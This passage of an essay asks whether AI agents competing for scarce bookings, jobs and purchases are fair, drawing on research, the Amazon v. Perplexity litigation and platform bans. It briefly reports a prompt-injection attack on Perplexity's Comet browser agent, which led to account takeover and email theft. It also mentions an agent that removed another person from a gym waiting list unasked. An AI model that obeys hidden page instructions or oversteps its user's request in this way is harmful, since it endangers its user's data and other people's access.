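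Hosts rely on such limits without noticing, so the fact that a restaurant has no rule about software is poor evidence that it would have agreed to automated requests made while guests sleep. But the argument does not make every labour-saving agent unfair, because some effort serves no purpose. If a council's parking permit form takes two hours because it is badly designed, and there are permits for all, an agent that fills it in defeats no purpose worth protecting. Anyone who calls an agent's advantage unfair on these grounds has to say what purpose the effort served. For restaurants that is mostly guesswork, but for job applications there are now good data.

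### What employers lost when writing became cheap

A cover letter takes time to write, so an employer can learn something from the fact that an applicant wrote one. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to this information once large language models such as ChatGPT could write the letters. They used the internal records of Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Their sample covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

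Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal fitted its job by having an AI model grade it on nine points, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the task. The model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other. Galdin and Silbert counted a proposal as untailored if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying.

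Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals highly. On jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers were right to value tailoring, because workers who wrote more tailored proposals tended to put in more effort, and effort predicted whether they would finish the job. It did so even though workers spent an average of just under a minute and a half on each application.

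After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them. Good proposals no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated the effect of losing this information by itself. They built a model of the market before ChatGPT, removed the written proposals and simulated who would get hired. Workers in the top fifth by ability got 19% fewer jobs, and those in the bottom fifth got 14% more. Employers in the simulation had little other evidence of ability, since ratings and other visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in it. They relied on price instead, and abler workers tended to charge more.

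These shifts are simulated estimates of what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals, not counts of who lost work after 2022. Other evidence suggests the damage may be more limited. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared less about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly. Even so, the study concludes that language models make letters less informative.

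Unlike an employer, a restaurant doesn't read applications and may care little who its guests are. But the Freelancer.com figures show that a small effort that nobody requires can give a host information it depends on, and that this information can disappear when the effort does. The workers who used the AI tool didn't have to lie or break a rule for this to happen, and the site itself had offered them the tool.

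### Whom an agent acts for, and how much it takes

In the summer of 2026, the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail tried using an AI bot to get a booking that many people wanted. *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026) reports that the newspaper found it remarkably easy to take the place as soon as it became available. Isaacs asked Keiwan Wind, who teaches information systems at McMaster University, about the experiment. Wind thought it showed that getting bookings this way had become much easier, but not that many people were doing it.

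Wind proposes asking whom a visitor to a booking site acts for, how much a single person or organisation behind it is acquiring, and whether any automation assists somebody or serves to get round rules meant to give people equal access. Wind thinks that asking whether the visitor is a bot misses the ethical point. An agent that helps one person through a website may be legitimate, Wind says, while a network that looks like hundreds of people and buys in bulk for one company is very different. Everyone would notice if one person stood in a physical queue holding 200 places for a reseller.

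The first two questions work well against resellers, and their answers are facts that a host could at least try to check. acroll's *The machine fights back* draws a similar line between a citizen who automates a check on his own tax status and a bot that submits 1,800 grant applications for someone.

But they don't identify the problem in the example of the forty seekers. There, each of the eight agents acts for one person and takes one place, and the other thirty-two people still lose most of their chance. Whether this is unfair then depends on whether the agents are assisting people or evading the rule, and an agent can do both at once. The agent that found the table in Oakland assisted its principal by sparing him the watching that the other diners had to do. Deciding whether that counts as assistance or evasion requires a view of what the watching was for.

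### People whom queues already left out

Many people will have little sympathy for a rule that rewards whoever is free at noon. Wind says first come, first served already favoured people with flexible schedules, fast internet and the skill to use it. Bioethicists have similarly complained that queues for medical care tend to favour patients who are richer, better educated or better connected. *Setting priorities fairly in response to Covid-19* (Wasserman, Persad and Millum, 2020) lists the flaws of first come, first served among the points on which reasonable people should not differ. Millum defended queues in the same year, but only where people have roughly equal claims and are about equally able to join.

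A nurse who is working on a ward at noon cannot book a table by hand. With an agent, she has the same chance as a person with a desk job. If the queue was meant to give everyone an equal chance, her agent helps it do so. The agent also serves the aim of finding keen guests, provided she is keen, because being at work at noon is unrelated to how much she wants to eat there.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that queues were fair until agents spoiled them. It doesn't show that agents make queues fairer overall, because agents also help people who already had an advantage. Wind expects AI to amplify the old inequalities, and worries that agents could find cheap local campsites for wealthier people anywhere in the world. *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) offers some theoretical support. It models a queue with a paid fast lane, and finds that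 income alone determines who wants the fast lane, however much each person values the service. If good agents cost money, a noon release that used to favour people with free time could start to favour people with money. In Corvalan's model, middle earners pay for the fast lane although they like the single free queue at least as well. Some people will probably use agents even though they would be at least as happy if nobody did.

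### The hours that agents save

Money that a diner pays goes to the restaurant, but nobody receives the hour a diner spends refreshing a page to get a table. If forty people each spend half an hour trying to get one of ten tables, they use up twenty hours between them, and thirty of them get nothing. The economist Steven Landsburg takes the same view of ordinary lines in *How to Shorten Waiting Lines*, where he points out that someone who spends half a minute at a drinking fountain while ten people wait takes five minutes of their time in all. When people need what they are waiting for, the wait can be cruel as well as wasteful. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the example of Soviet citizens queueing for bread, which the state kept cheap.

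By abolishing the wait, agents would benefit everyone if the wait had no use and people stopped competing once it was gone, but people may well keep competing. In the Oklahoma land rushes, thousands of settlers raced to claim plots that the US government was giving away. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes*, a study of more than 73,000 claims, found that when racing became cheaper, people raced faster, which used up gains they might otherwise have kept. Diners with agents could likewise start paying for faster ones. Unless that spending grew very large, it would still waste less than having forty people spend their lunch hours waiting.

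The wait may also have had a use. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers no longer spend time writing proposals, and the results include that saving. Workers still end up 4% worse off, largely because wages fall, while employers gain slightly. The market as a whole loses about 1%, so the information in the proposals was worth slightly more than the time spent writing them. A restaurant probably learns less from a noon click than an employer learns from a proposal, so for restaurant bookings the time saved could easily be worth more than the information lost.

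That is a good reason for a restaurant to stop using a race at noon. It is a weaker reason for one diner to send an agent while the others still have to wait, because their time is still wasted and they are now less likely to get a table. The nurse has a better excuse than most because she could not have joined them, but she too needs access to an agent that is fast enough.

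## The view that fairness depends on who has an agent

Suppose the nurse cannot afford an agent fast enough to get a table, and another diner can. Some people would call the other diner's advantage unfair for that reason alone. In their view, an agent's speed or skill is unfair while some competitors cannot have a comparable agent, and stops being unfair once everyone can. The purpose of the queue doesn't matter to them, and neither does how the agent works, as long as it is honest.

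On this view, someone who could have an agent but prefers to book by hand has no grounds for complaint. Judging when two agents are comparable is harder, because they can differ in several ways at once.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides the differences into three dimensions. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, digital skills and whether anyone offers one where they live. Quality covers reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service). Quantity is how many agents a person can run. Several weaker agents can sometimes outdo one better agent, although the gains shrink when the agents are much alike.

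People have always competed with unequal tools, but Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier tools in two ways. People can hand over whole tasks to many agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents also bid and bargain against each other, so the result may depend more on the agents than on what the people they act for do.

Rich people have long delegated tasks such as phoning restaurants to assistants. The main change is the price, since a hundred assistants used to cost a hundred salaries. Direct competition between AI agents is newer, and Anthropic has tested what happens when some agents are better than others.

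### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

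Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, meaning that people met afterward to hand over the goods their agents had traded. Participants did not learn which market it was until they had answered a survey about all four. It was an all-Opus market, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

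The table shows how much difference it made to have Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
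| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its principal about an eighth of an item's price, whether it was buying or selling. Some gaps were much wider. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

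Participants also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got in the Opus market and 11 preferred what they got in the Haiku market. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

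The survey only weakly supports that. With 28 people, the split needed to be at least 20 to 8 to reach the usual standard of significance, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. A broken bike also has no single fair price, so a seller might know that $38 is less than $65 and still think that both deals were fair.

Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the experiment is good evidence that the better model caused the better results in this market. It is much weaker evidence of how much people would lose elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading cheap second-hand goods with colleagues, and 17 of the 69 did not finish the survey. Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. Since the real market used only Opus, nobody lost money by having Haiku, and a seller who was really $27 worse off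 might have examined the price more closely.

Giving everyone the same model might not make their agents equal either. In *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf, some were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted, a skill termed "machine fluency". Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, reports that results varied, if anything, more than when people negotiated with each other directly. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices.

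### Losses that people do not see

A diner who fails to get a table knows it, but someone whose agent pays $3 too much sees only a completed purchase. That person has no reason to complain, switch to a better agent or pay for one. The company behind the weak agent has little reason to improve it, because its customers are content.

This is a problem for the view that competition will eliminate bad agents. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that when switching is easy, people quickly identify and abandon agents that serve them badly. But people first have to notice that they are being served badly. Anthropic found the gap by running the same market four times, which no ordinary shopper can do.

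Sharp and colleagues add that existing law is poorly suited to such losses, because they can build up from many small disadvantages without any single clear wrong. But someone other than the shopper can look for them by comparing free and premium agents on standard tasks, as Sharp and colleagues suggest. A consumer magazine could publish the results, as it does for washing machines.

None of this shows that a seller using Opus wrongs a buyer using Haiku. It supports telling people how good their agents are more strongly than it supports stopping anyone from using a good one.

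### Unequal tools in other competitions

Most competition involves unequal tools and unequal help. Some diners have faster internet connections than others, and one side in a lawsuit often has the better lawyer. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies already tolerate large gaps in access to legal and financial advice, and leave open whether a stricter standard should apply to agents.

A gap can be unfair even if people tolerate it. But someone who objects to a rival's agent and not to a rival's lawyer or concierge has to explain the difference. The stakes seem to matter more than the kind of help. Many countries pay for lawyers for poor defendants but presumably not for concierges for poor diners, because going to prison is much worse than eating somewhere else. By the same reasoning, unequal agents would be seriously unfair when people compete for doctors' appointments and only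 slightly unfair when they compete for steakhouse tables.

### What happens when everyone has one

Equal access may also leave everyone where they started, except that they now have agents to pay for, like the forty seekers in the earlier example. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of junior academic jobs. Senior researchers use AI to increase the visible output of their assistants, who are competing for higher academic positions. Each researcher who does this makes the others' assistants look worse by comparison. This race is the model's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which nobody could do better by changing their own choice alone, yet it leaves them collectively worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, reach a similar result by treating the design of agents as a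 game, and argue for mediators that would change the designers' incentives.

The race might not end once everyone has an agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that people will want their agents to negotiate faster and faster, much as high-frequency traders want ever faster trades in share markets.

Someone who holds the equal-access view can accept all of this, since a race that wastes everyone's money may still be fair. The objection is also weaker for bargaining than for restaurant tables. When there are only twelve seats, one diner's gain is another's loss, but two agents may find a trade that helps both their principals and that neither person would have bothered to look for. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one it used. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make searching and bargaining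 cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices less transparent.

### Ways to make access more equal

Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents to people on low incomes, much as governments provide public defenders. They could also give out vouchers or credits for computing time, which would be generous for healthcare and education but not for trivial disputes. Krier expects the cost to fall, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Sharp and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, universal basic agency, in which everyone is entitled, as a matter of justice, to a good enough agent, even if other people have better ones or more of them.

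Some evidence suggests that a merely decent agent would prevent the worst bargains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models of different ability in simulated supply-chain negotiations. At least one side took a loss in 22.4% of agreements with the least capable models, 0.6% with mid-tier models and none with the best, so nearly all the improvement came from replacing the weakest models.

A decent agent is much less useful when the fastest agents win. If the best agents book every table within two seconds, one that needs three seconds gets nothing. The comparison with phones also leaves out quantity, since a billionaire with an ordinary phone can still pay to run a thousand agents. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that relied on one supplier could lock people into that supplier's product and weaken competition.

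A free agent may not fully serve its user's interests, either. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect agents from the big internet platforms to serve the platforms' interests, for example by favouring the platforms' products. They want the public to have access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns.

Tomašev and colleagues would equalise what agents can spend, without equalising the agents themselves. Their proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same resources. Each user would get the same amount of virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. If restaurants joined the scheme, Ana might spend most of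 her month's credits on one dinner, while Carl, who hardly cares about that dinner, would save his for something else. The bids would show how much each person wanted the dinner, which a race between agents does not, and having more money would not help.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people without agents would be left out unless something else took account of their wishes. The credits would also have to stay separate from ordinary money. Krier observes that a poor farmer who urgently needs cash might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory, and poor users could sell their credits for the same reason.

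Kapoor and colleagues briefly suggest that people could tell their agents to deal only with agents of the same capability level, which might slow the race for better ones. Agents would carry credentials showing what they can do, and independent clearinghouses would handle their transactions. This might help with bargaining, but it wouldn't help diners competing for a table, because they don't deal with each other. It would also give people with weak agents fewer trading partners. In a mixed Project Deal market, a buyer with Haiku could have bought the bike only if its seller had Haiku too. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues mention both capability matching and baseline agents in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), and doubt that a solution will come easily.

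### Banning agents for everyone

Banning agents for everyone would make access to them equal, but it would leave older inequalities in place and might widen them. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy have now, such as lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* adds that people could take on tasks that were not worth the effort before, such as comparing insurance policies or negotiating a lease. Someone who speaks little English could have an agent write to landlords, and someone who doesn't know a restaurant's manager could have one watch for cancellations. These benefits are mostly predictions, but a ban would prevent them along with the harms, while people with money could still pay human assistants.

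Some disabled people would lose the most. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted people mainly used a mouse. The blind and low-vision people relied mainly on the keyboard, often with a screen reader (software that reads the page aloud), and generally needed more steps. A blind diner who tries to book at noon may lose the last table while still listening to the list of times, so an agent may be their only realistic way to compete.

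Agents do not yet remove the disadvantage. *Morae* (2025) cites earlier research in which agents made computers simpler to use than screen readers did. But in *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent for three weeks, and it fully carried out only 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. In one case it wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins, an error a sighted user could have caught by glancing at the menu. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, and the work was mostly in office programs, so a current agent may well do better at booking a table.

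Blind users also have trouble supervising an agent, because most agents work by looking at the screen and clicking, as sighted people do. In Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of the tasks in its usual way, but only 41.7% when limited to the keyboard and 28.3% when limited to a magnified screen. A blind diner may therefore get less help from an agent than other diners get from the same one.

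A host that bans agents may not mean to exclude these customers. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, a comment on Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, warns that letting websites forbid user-side tools could also affect screen readers. A restaurant could make an exception for disabled diners, but it would have to ask for proof of disability or take everyone's word for it.

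## The view that whoever runs the sale or contest decides

Some people think a restaurant may require customers to book tables themselves, whatever its reasons for banning AI agents, because the tables are the restaurant's to give. In their view, an agent that requests a table anyway competes unfairly, even if it is honest, slow and polite. Their opponents hold that people may use any tool to do what they may do by hand. These opponents also suspect that many businesses ban agents to protect their advertising or their hold on customers, not to protect the people competing against agents.

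### Hosts' rules and users' tools

The host's case is strongest in contests. A marathon organiser may hold a race for runners only, without having to show that bicycles do any harm. A cyclist who slips in and wins has cheated everyone who ran. In the same way, a chess club may hold a tournament for people only, and a radio station may promise tickets to the first person who phones.

The case for letting the host decide is less clear for sales than for contests. The ban on bicycles defines what runners are competing at, while a shop's rule about how to place an order may have nothing to do with competition. A host's wishes also count for less when people cannot go elsewhere, as when parents have to accept the rules of the only public pool in town.

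If the host's decision is final, the host can also make the use of agents fair by allowing it. OpenTable partners with Meta, so a diner who books there by hand would have no grounds to complain about someone who books through Meta's agent, Muse. The view is harder to apply when the booking site allows agents and the restaurant doesn't, because they are both the host.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former employee of the browser maker Mozilla, argues for the user's side. Engineers call a browser a "user agent" because it acts for the person using it. People already use browsers to block ads or translate pages without asking the website, and the post treats an AI agent as another such feature. If a shop could use its terms to dictate what software its customers use, a news site could forbid ad blockers and sue the companies that make them.

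The comparison with ad blocking fits ordinary shopping better than it fits competition for scarce places. Blocking ads takes nothing from other readers, but a diner whose agent books the last table keeps someone else from getting it. A right to choose one's own tools doesn't obviously include a right to use them against people who have agreed to do without them.

Hosts can also cite security concerns. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent may follow them as if they came from its principal. The browser company Brave demonstrated this on Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. A user who asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page could lose control of their Perplexity account and have their email stolen. According to Educated Guesswork, such attacks are no worse than those that ordinary browser faults allow, and they probably aren't the only reason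 Amazon took Perplexity to court.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet agent can log into a shopper's Amazon account and buy things. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Amazon's complaint that Perplexity was trespassing, even if the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". The Decoder's *US appeals court allows Perplexity's AI shopping agent back on Amazon* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep customers away from Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements.

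Much of the quarrel was about the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify itself when it asks for a page. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't tell from it that an agent was at work. Amazon said that a truthful string would have let it block the agent. Educated Guesswork points out that browsers have sent misleading strings for years, because some websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Vivaldi, a small browser, mostly uses Chrome's string, and Chrome's own string also names Mozilla and Safari. The practice is easier to excuse in Vivaldi, which wants pages to display properly, than in Perplexity, which knew that Amazon wanted its agent to stay out.

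On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in force while the case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the shopper's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* explains that the judge treated the shopper's permission and Amazon's authorization as separate requirements. On that reading, a shopper could not let an agent in unless Amazon agreed.

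The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold and then threw it out on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges took access to mean entering it. They therefore had to decide who enters Amazon's computers when a shopper uses Comet. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the steps:

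1. The browser, running on the shopper's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The agent takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The agent carries out the instructions in the shopper's browser.

Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's, a point the judges took from a brief by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) and four other organisations. The agent could not be the one entering either, because the law applies to persons. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the shopper as the one entering. Since the claim failed at this step, the missing label could not change the outcome.

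The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because shoppers who chose to use an agent would blame the agent if it shopped badly. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

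Amazon's lawyer had argued that the shopper could not be the only one entering, because everything stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Eric Tung, one of the judges at the June hearing, had suggested another possibility, that the shopper hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Educated Guesswork replies to Amazon that Perplexity could supply a smaller model that runs on the shopper's computer, and that Amazon would hardly be happier. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the court's reasoning as a guide to fairness, because if it makes no moral difference where the model runs, it also matters little whose computers exchange messages.

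The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent under other laws, and whether on different facts it might control the agent so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's computers. They noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. So the decision establishes only that this anti-hacking law was probably the wrong way to stop Perplexity, not that there is a right to use an agent against a host's wishes.

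Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, and no judge asked for a vote. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the district court narrowed the new suit but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed.

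### Who answers for what an agent does

If the shopper, rather than the agent, counts as the one entering the store, the shopper may also be to blame for breaking its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that if anyone is breaking Amazon's conditions, it is the customers, because the rules on agents apply to people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". A shop has little to gain from suing its customers, but it can close their accounts, as Resy did to the man who wanted a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib.

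Blaming only the user seems wrong, though. A shopper decides to send an agent to Amazon, but the developer decides how it behaves there. Perplexity chose Comet's label, and most Comet users have probably never heard of a user-agent string. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for where they send an agent and developers for the methods they build in for everyone.

An older case, which Ticketmaster won against RMG in 2007, gives this some support. RMG made software that ticket brokers used to get scarce seats. The facts are still unclear, but as Goldman understands them, RMG gave brokers the software and also routed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. The brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG did a good deal to help them.

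National Law Review (2026) lists facts that could make a developer responsible in future cases. The developer's own servers might contact the host directly, for example, or its agent might get around a technical barrier or act without a specific instruction from the user. The last two would matter in a case like the Melbourne gym incident. If an agent is only its user's tool, then Bird himself removed the other member from the waiting list, though he had never asked for that. A developer can make such behaviour rarer for all its users at once, whereas a user often discovers it too late.

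### The bans on Muse and at United

Unlike Comet, Muse does not run on the shopper's own machine, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect Meta. Amazon nevertheless relied on its terms, which Meta had not agreed to, when it began blocking Muse on 20 September. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) quotes Amazon's notice to shoppers that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

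Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would visit the store, and that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said publicly that Muse keeps passwords in a part of the user's cloud computer that the AI model cannot see. Two days after the block, Search Engine Journal had found no independent check of Meta's claim and no published evidence for Amazon's complaint.

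An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon roughly follows this principle itself. Its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). But Amazon also has a strong commercial reason to keep other companies' agents away. Its advertising business depends on people looking at its pages, and NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* reports that this business earned $68.6 billion in 2025.

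United Airlines announced its ban on 11 November. It said customers who share their login details with an agent may expose sensitive information, and the agent may buy the wrong thing or spend their frequent-flyer miles. It also said an agent that checks a traveller in could break federal rules, because travellers have to confirm for themselves that their bags contain nothing forbidden. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* also reports that Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, thinks United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between it and its customers. Flight searches also cost airlines money, and agents make a lot of them.

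The rule about bags is a reason to make travellers check in for themselves, but it hardly justifies stopping an agent from buying the ticket. The worry about miles is more serious, though limiting what agents may do in an account might address it.

Other hosts have allowed agents. Southwest Airlines lets ChatGPT users see its flights in the app and continue from there to its website, and the e-commerce company Shopify confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform. These choices show that a large seller can accept some agents, but Southwest opened its flights to a partner's app, which is a much smaller step than admitting every agent.

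### A model of who should hold the right

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare three options for who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent: the platform, the user, or the platform subject to a certificate. They define a delegation right as a right to have software do what the account holder may already do by hand. The user must be able to withdraw the permission, and the agent must act in the user's name and do nothing that the account does not allow. The right would not cover defeating a CAPTCHA or ignoring a limit on how often software may send requests.

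In the model, a user, an agent company and a platform each invest before knowing how they will share the gains. The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across every order in which they could join.

Suppose, in a much simpler version with invented numbers, that a user and an agent company must spend $60 to make an agent work well on one shop's site, and that the agent will then save the user $100. If the shop can block the agent afterwards, it can demand half of the $100 in return for allowing it. The user and the company would spend $60 and get back only $50, so they never build the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

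If the user has an absolute right to the agent, they build it and come out $40 ahead. But suppose the agent does $30 of harm to others, say by leaking data, and $10 of extra work would prevent this. The company has no reason to spend the $10. Under the third arrangement, which Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, the shop may refuse any agent that fails a safety standard, but may not refuse one that meets it just for being automated. The company then spends the $10 so that its agent meets the standard.

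| Who decides | Gain to user and agent company | Harm to others | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The user | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| The platform, unless the agent has a certificate | $30 | $0 | $30 |

The platform's veto would be best if the numbers were different, for instance if the harm were $200 and nobody could prevent it. Zhang and Xu likewise conclude that no single rule suits every site. Agents create a lot of value in shopping, where they compare prices and products. In a messaging account, an agent also reads messages from other people who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the model with values they chose and do not estimate what any real ban costs.

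Certified delegation looks like a sensible compromise between a shop and its customer, as long as the shop doesn't write the standard. It does less for rivals, who are not among the three parties. The agent that Resy blocked would probably fail the standard because of its rate of requests. An agent that asks once, at exactly noon, would pass and could still beat every diner who asks by hand. Zhang and Xu start from the idea that people should be able to do by machine what they may do by hand, but someone who values the effort of asking would deny this.

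### When a ban concerns rivals

Many cinemas forbid customers to bring their own food because they want to sell popcorn. Someone who smuggles in a sandwich breaks the rule and perhaps wrongs the cinema, but doesn't cheat the rest of the audience. Similarly, some bans on agents serve the interests of whoever runs the sale or contest, and breaking them doesn't cheat the other competitors.

One way to tell whether a host bans agents to protect human customers is to ask whether it would still want the ban if it had enough for everyone. Amazon presumably would, since it can usually sell the same item to the next customer, so people who shop by hand lose nothing when an agent buys one. United's reasons, both stated and commercial, would apply equally to a half-empty plane. A restaurant that bans agents at noon to give ordinary diners a chance would not need the ban for that purpose if it could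 seat everyone, though it might still want one because of mistaken bookings and late cancellations. A host that bans other companies' agents while offering its own, as Amazon does with Alexa for Shopping, can't be trying to reserve shopping for people.

A host's motive for banning agents doesn't settle whether someone who breaks the ban wrongs a rival. Suppose United has one seat left at its lowest fare. One traveller would like to use an agent but respects United's ban and checks the price by hand each morning. Another has an agent watch all night, and it buys the seat. United wasn't thinking of the first traveller when it banned agents, but that traveller went without one because of the ban, and the second traveller gained as a result.

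John and Millum's duty of fair play would support the first traveller's complaint only if the ban is part of an arrangement that benefits travellers in general. The complaint is sound if the ban keeps their miles and payment details safe. But if it only spares United from dealing with another intermediary, the first traveller gave up using an agent for the airline's benefit, and has at least as much reason to be annoyed with United as with the person who got the seat.

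## Whether speed alone can be unfair: stock exchanges, online auctions and games

When a host has no rule about AI agents, an honest agent may win just because it asked first. People who object only to dishonesty and rule-breaking treat this speed as a kind of competence, like a runner's. Machines were faster than people on stock exchanges, in online auctions and in computer games before anyone could send an AI agent to book a table. People in all three fields have argued about whether that was fair.

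### Traders who pick off old prices

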